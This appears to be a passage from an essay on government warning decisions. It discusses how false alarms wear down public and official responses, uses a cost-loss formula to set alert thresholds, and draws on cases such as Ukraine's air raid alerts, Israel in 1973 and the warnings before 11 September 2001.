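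Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, built this reaction into the cost-loss model by assuming that fewer people act on warnings when a larger share of them prove false. With C/L at 1 percent and people moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold for warning was about 30 percent, and using it instead of 1 percent cut the average cost by more than half. But when events were rare and people very intolerant, raising the threshold cut costs by less than 5 percent, because people responded only to near-certain warnings, which were almost never issued. This is discouraging for intelligence warnings, which concern rare events. Roulston and Smith also acknowledged that nobody knew much about how compliance varies with the threshold.

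About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies disagree about how this affects people's responses. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found that the share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The survey relied on people's own reports of their behavior. An earlier study by Simmons and Sutter, cited in the paper, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A University of Washington experiment, described by PreventionWeb, found that false alarms made people less likely to follow weather warnings.

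The best wartime evidence comes from Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track movement after more than 3,000 air raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first but responded much less as the war went on. The researchers estimated that the public's response prevented 35 to 45 percent of potential civilian casualties, and that people could have avoided 8 to 15 percent of the observed casualties if they had kept responding as they did at the start. These estimates rely on assumptions about how movement affects casualties.

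In Ukraine, responses to alerts weakened fastest where people had recently spent the most time under alert. Responses also weakened where the alerts were more informative, so the decline does not seem to have come from people learning that alerts were often false. If governments respond the same way, improving accuracy will not be enough, and officials should also limit how long they keep people on alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the response was almost twice as large on days when the government also sent special nationwide messages about Russian operations, which suggests that explaining the danger helps.

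The evidence on how senior officials respond to false alarms is mostly the judgment of practitioners. Davis (2003), who had worked for the CIA since 1956, wrote that policymakers reject or delay action partly because they remember earlier warnings that proved false and worry about what else they could have done with the money and forces. It is better for analysts to state a probability than to warn only when they are nearly certain, which would often be too late. A reader who was told 30 percent should expect most such warnings to come to nothing. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) also recommends being open about false alarms to maintain trust.

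### Objections

Even if the probabilities are guesses, the official does not always need a precise one. With the example's costs, waiting for a poorer review with q at 0.1 is the best choice for any probability of attack between about 6 and 51 percent. Officials who disagree about whether the risk is 15 or 45 percent can still agree to wait a day. If their estimates range from 40 to 80 percent, the calculation shows that their disagreement affects the choice and that the reviewers should concentrate on it.

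A more serious problem is that a probability may depend on an assumption nobody has examined. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, reported that the mistaken forecasts before the invasion of Kuwait rested on the belief that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. An official who put a low probability based on that belief into the formula would have got the wrong answer. Analysts should name the assumption and say what the threat would be if it were wrong, so the official can calculate the result both ways.

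Another objection is that an adversary who knows the threshold can exploit it, either by keeping his preparations just below it or by provoking alerts until his opponent tires of responding. According to *Golda Meir*, a commentary in The Algemeiner, an Israeli army investigation found that Egypt and Syria knew how much weight Israel gave to signs that they were afraid to attack, so they supplied false information about their fears. Governments can keep their thresholds secret and use evidence that is hard to fake, such as the movement of ammunition, but neither method is reliable against a patient adversary. Precautions that a country can maintain all the time are safer, because the adversary gains nothing by avoiding an alert.

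A third objection is that the calculation ignores accountability and recorded dissent. Balakrishnan and colleagues thought the present system, in which people do most of the work, was slow but had a transparent chain of accountability and produced assessments that were easy to explain. The need for accountability and recorded dissent is rarely a reason to delay a reversible alert, since a named official can take responsibility for it immediately and agencies can record their objections within hours. It is a much better reason to delay a war, because a legislature or an ally that has to support the decision for years needs to know who disagreed and why, and nobody can supply that after the attack has begun.

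### Who sets the decision window

How long officials have to decide is usually partly their own choice, though they often treat it as fixed. They can't change a missile's flight time, for example, but they have to decide within it because of the policy of launch under attack.

Israel's window in 1973 also came from a policy of relying on reservists, who made up about 80 percent of its army. Its plans depended on at least two days' warning to mobilize them. In 1972, military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days was much more likely. Meir and Dayan believed they would get clear intelligence at least two days ahead, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history. They got only a few hours' warning. A larger standing army on the borders would have cost more every year but reduced the damage from a late warning.

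Such preparation gives reviewers more time. Under the formula, if stronger defenses cut the loss from a surprise attack in the example from 50 to 35, the perfect review is worth waiting for up to q = 0.93 instead of 0.58. The threshold for alerting also rises from 20 to 29 percent, which should reduce false alarms.

Rivalry can shorten the time both sides have to decide. In July 1914, European general staffs pressed for quick mobilization partly because each feared that its enemies would mobilize first. Neither side can safely slow down alone, so they need a way to reassure each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which important messages had taken hours to arrive.

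A hotline helps most with accidents and misunderstandings, when both governments want to avoid a war. It is little use against a leader planning a surprise attack, because he will lie. Advance notice of missile launches has a similar purpose, but it has to reach the people who monitor for launches. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and raised an alarm, although Norway had announced the launch in advance.

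Earlier strategic warning can lengthen the window without an adversary's cooperation. Davis compared it to a homeowner installing lights, locks and an alarm without knowing which night a burglar will come. He cited intelligence scholars who had argued that a well-prepared government with no specific warning limits the damage better than an unprepared government that has been warned. He worried that agencies were putting specific warning first. The staff cuts of the 1990s had fallen most heavily on long-range analysis, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 leaders moved still more analysts to detecting specific plots.

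Agencies can also use the extra time to decide in advance what would change their minds. In a method that Davis described, analysts name the few assumptions that support a judgment and list early signs that one of them is failing. If they agree on those signs months ahead, reviewers in a crisis only have to check whether the signs have appeared. Officials can also use this time to decide what they would give up for each precaution, which is hard to do calmly once troops are moving.

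Having more time does not guarantee that leaders will use it. According to Davis, the public record suggests that before September 2001 the agencies warned that a major al-Qaeda attack in the United States was increasingly likely, and policymakers believed them. The government still did not take protective measures equal to the threat. Davis thought officials might have committed more fully if the judgment had been their own, and he wanted them involved in warning analysis from the choice of subjects onward. That would take more of their time in quiet periods, when they have the least reason to spend it on threats that may never materialize.
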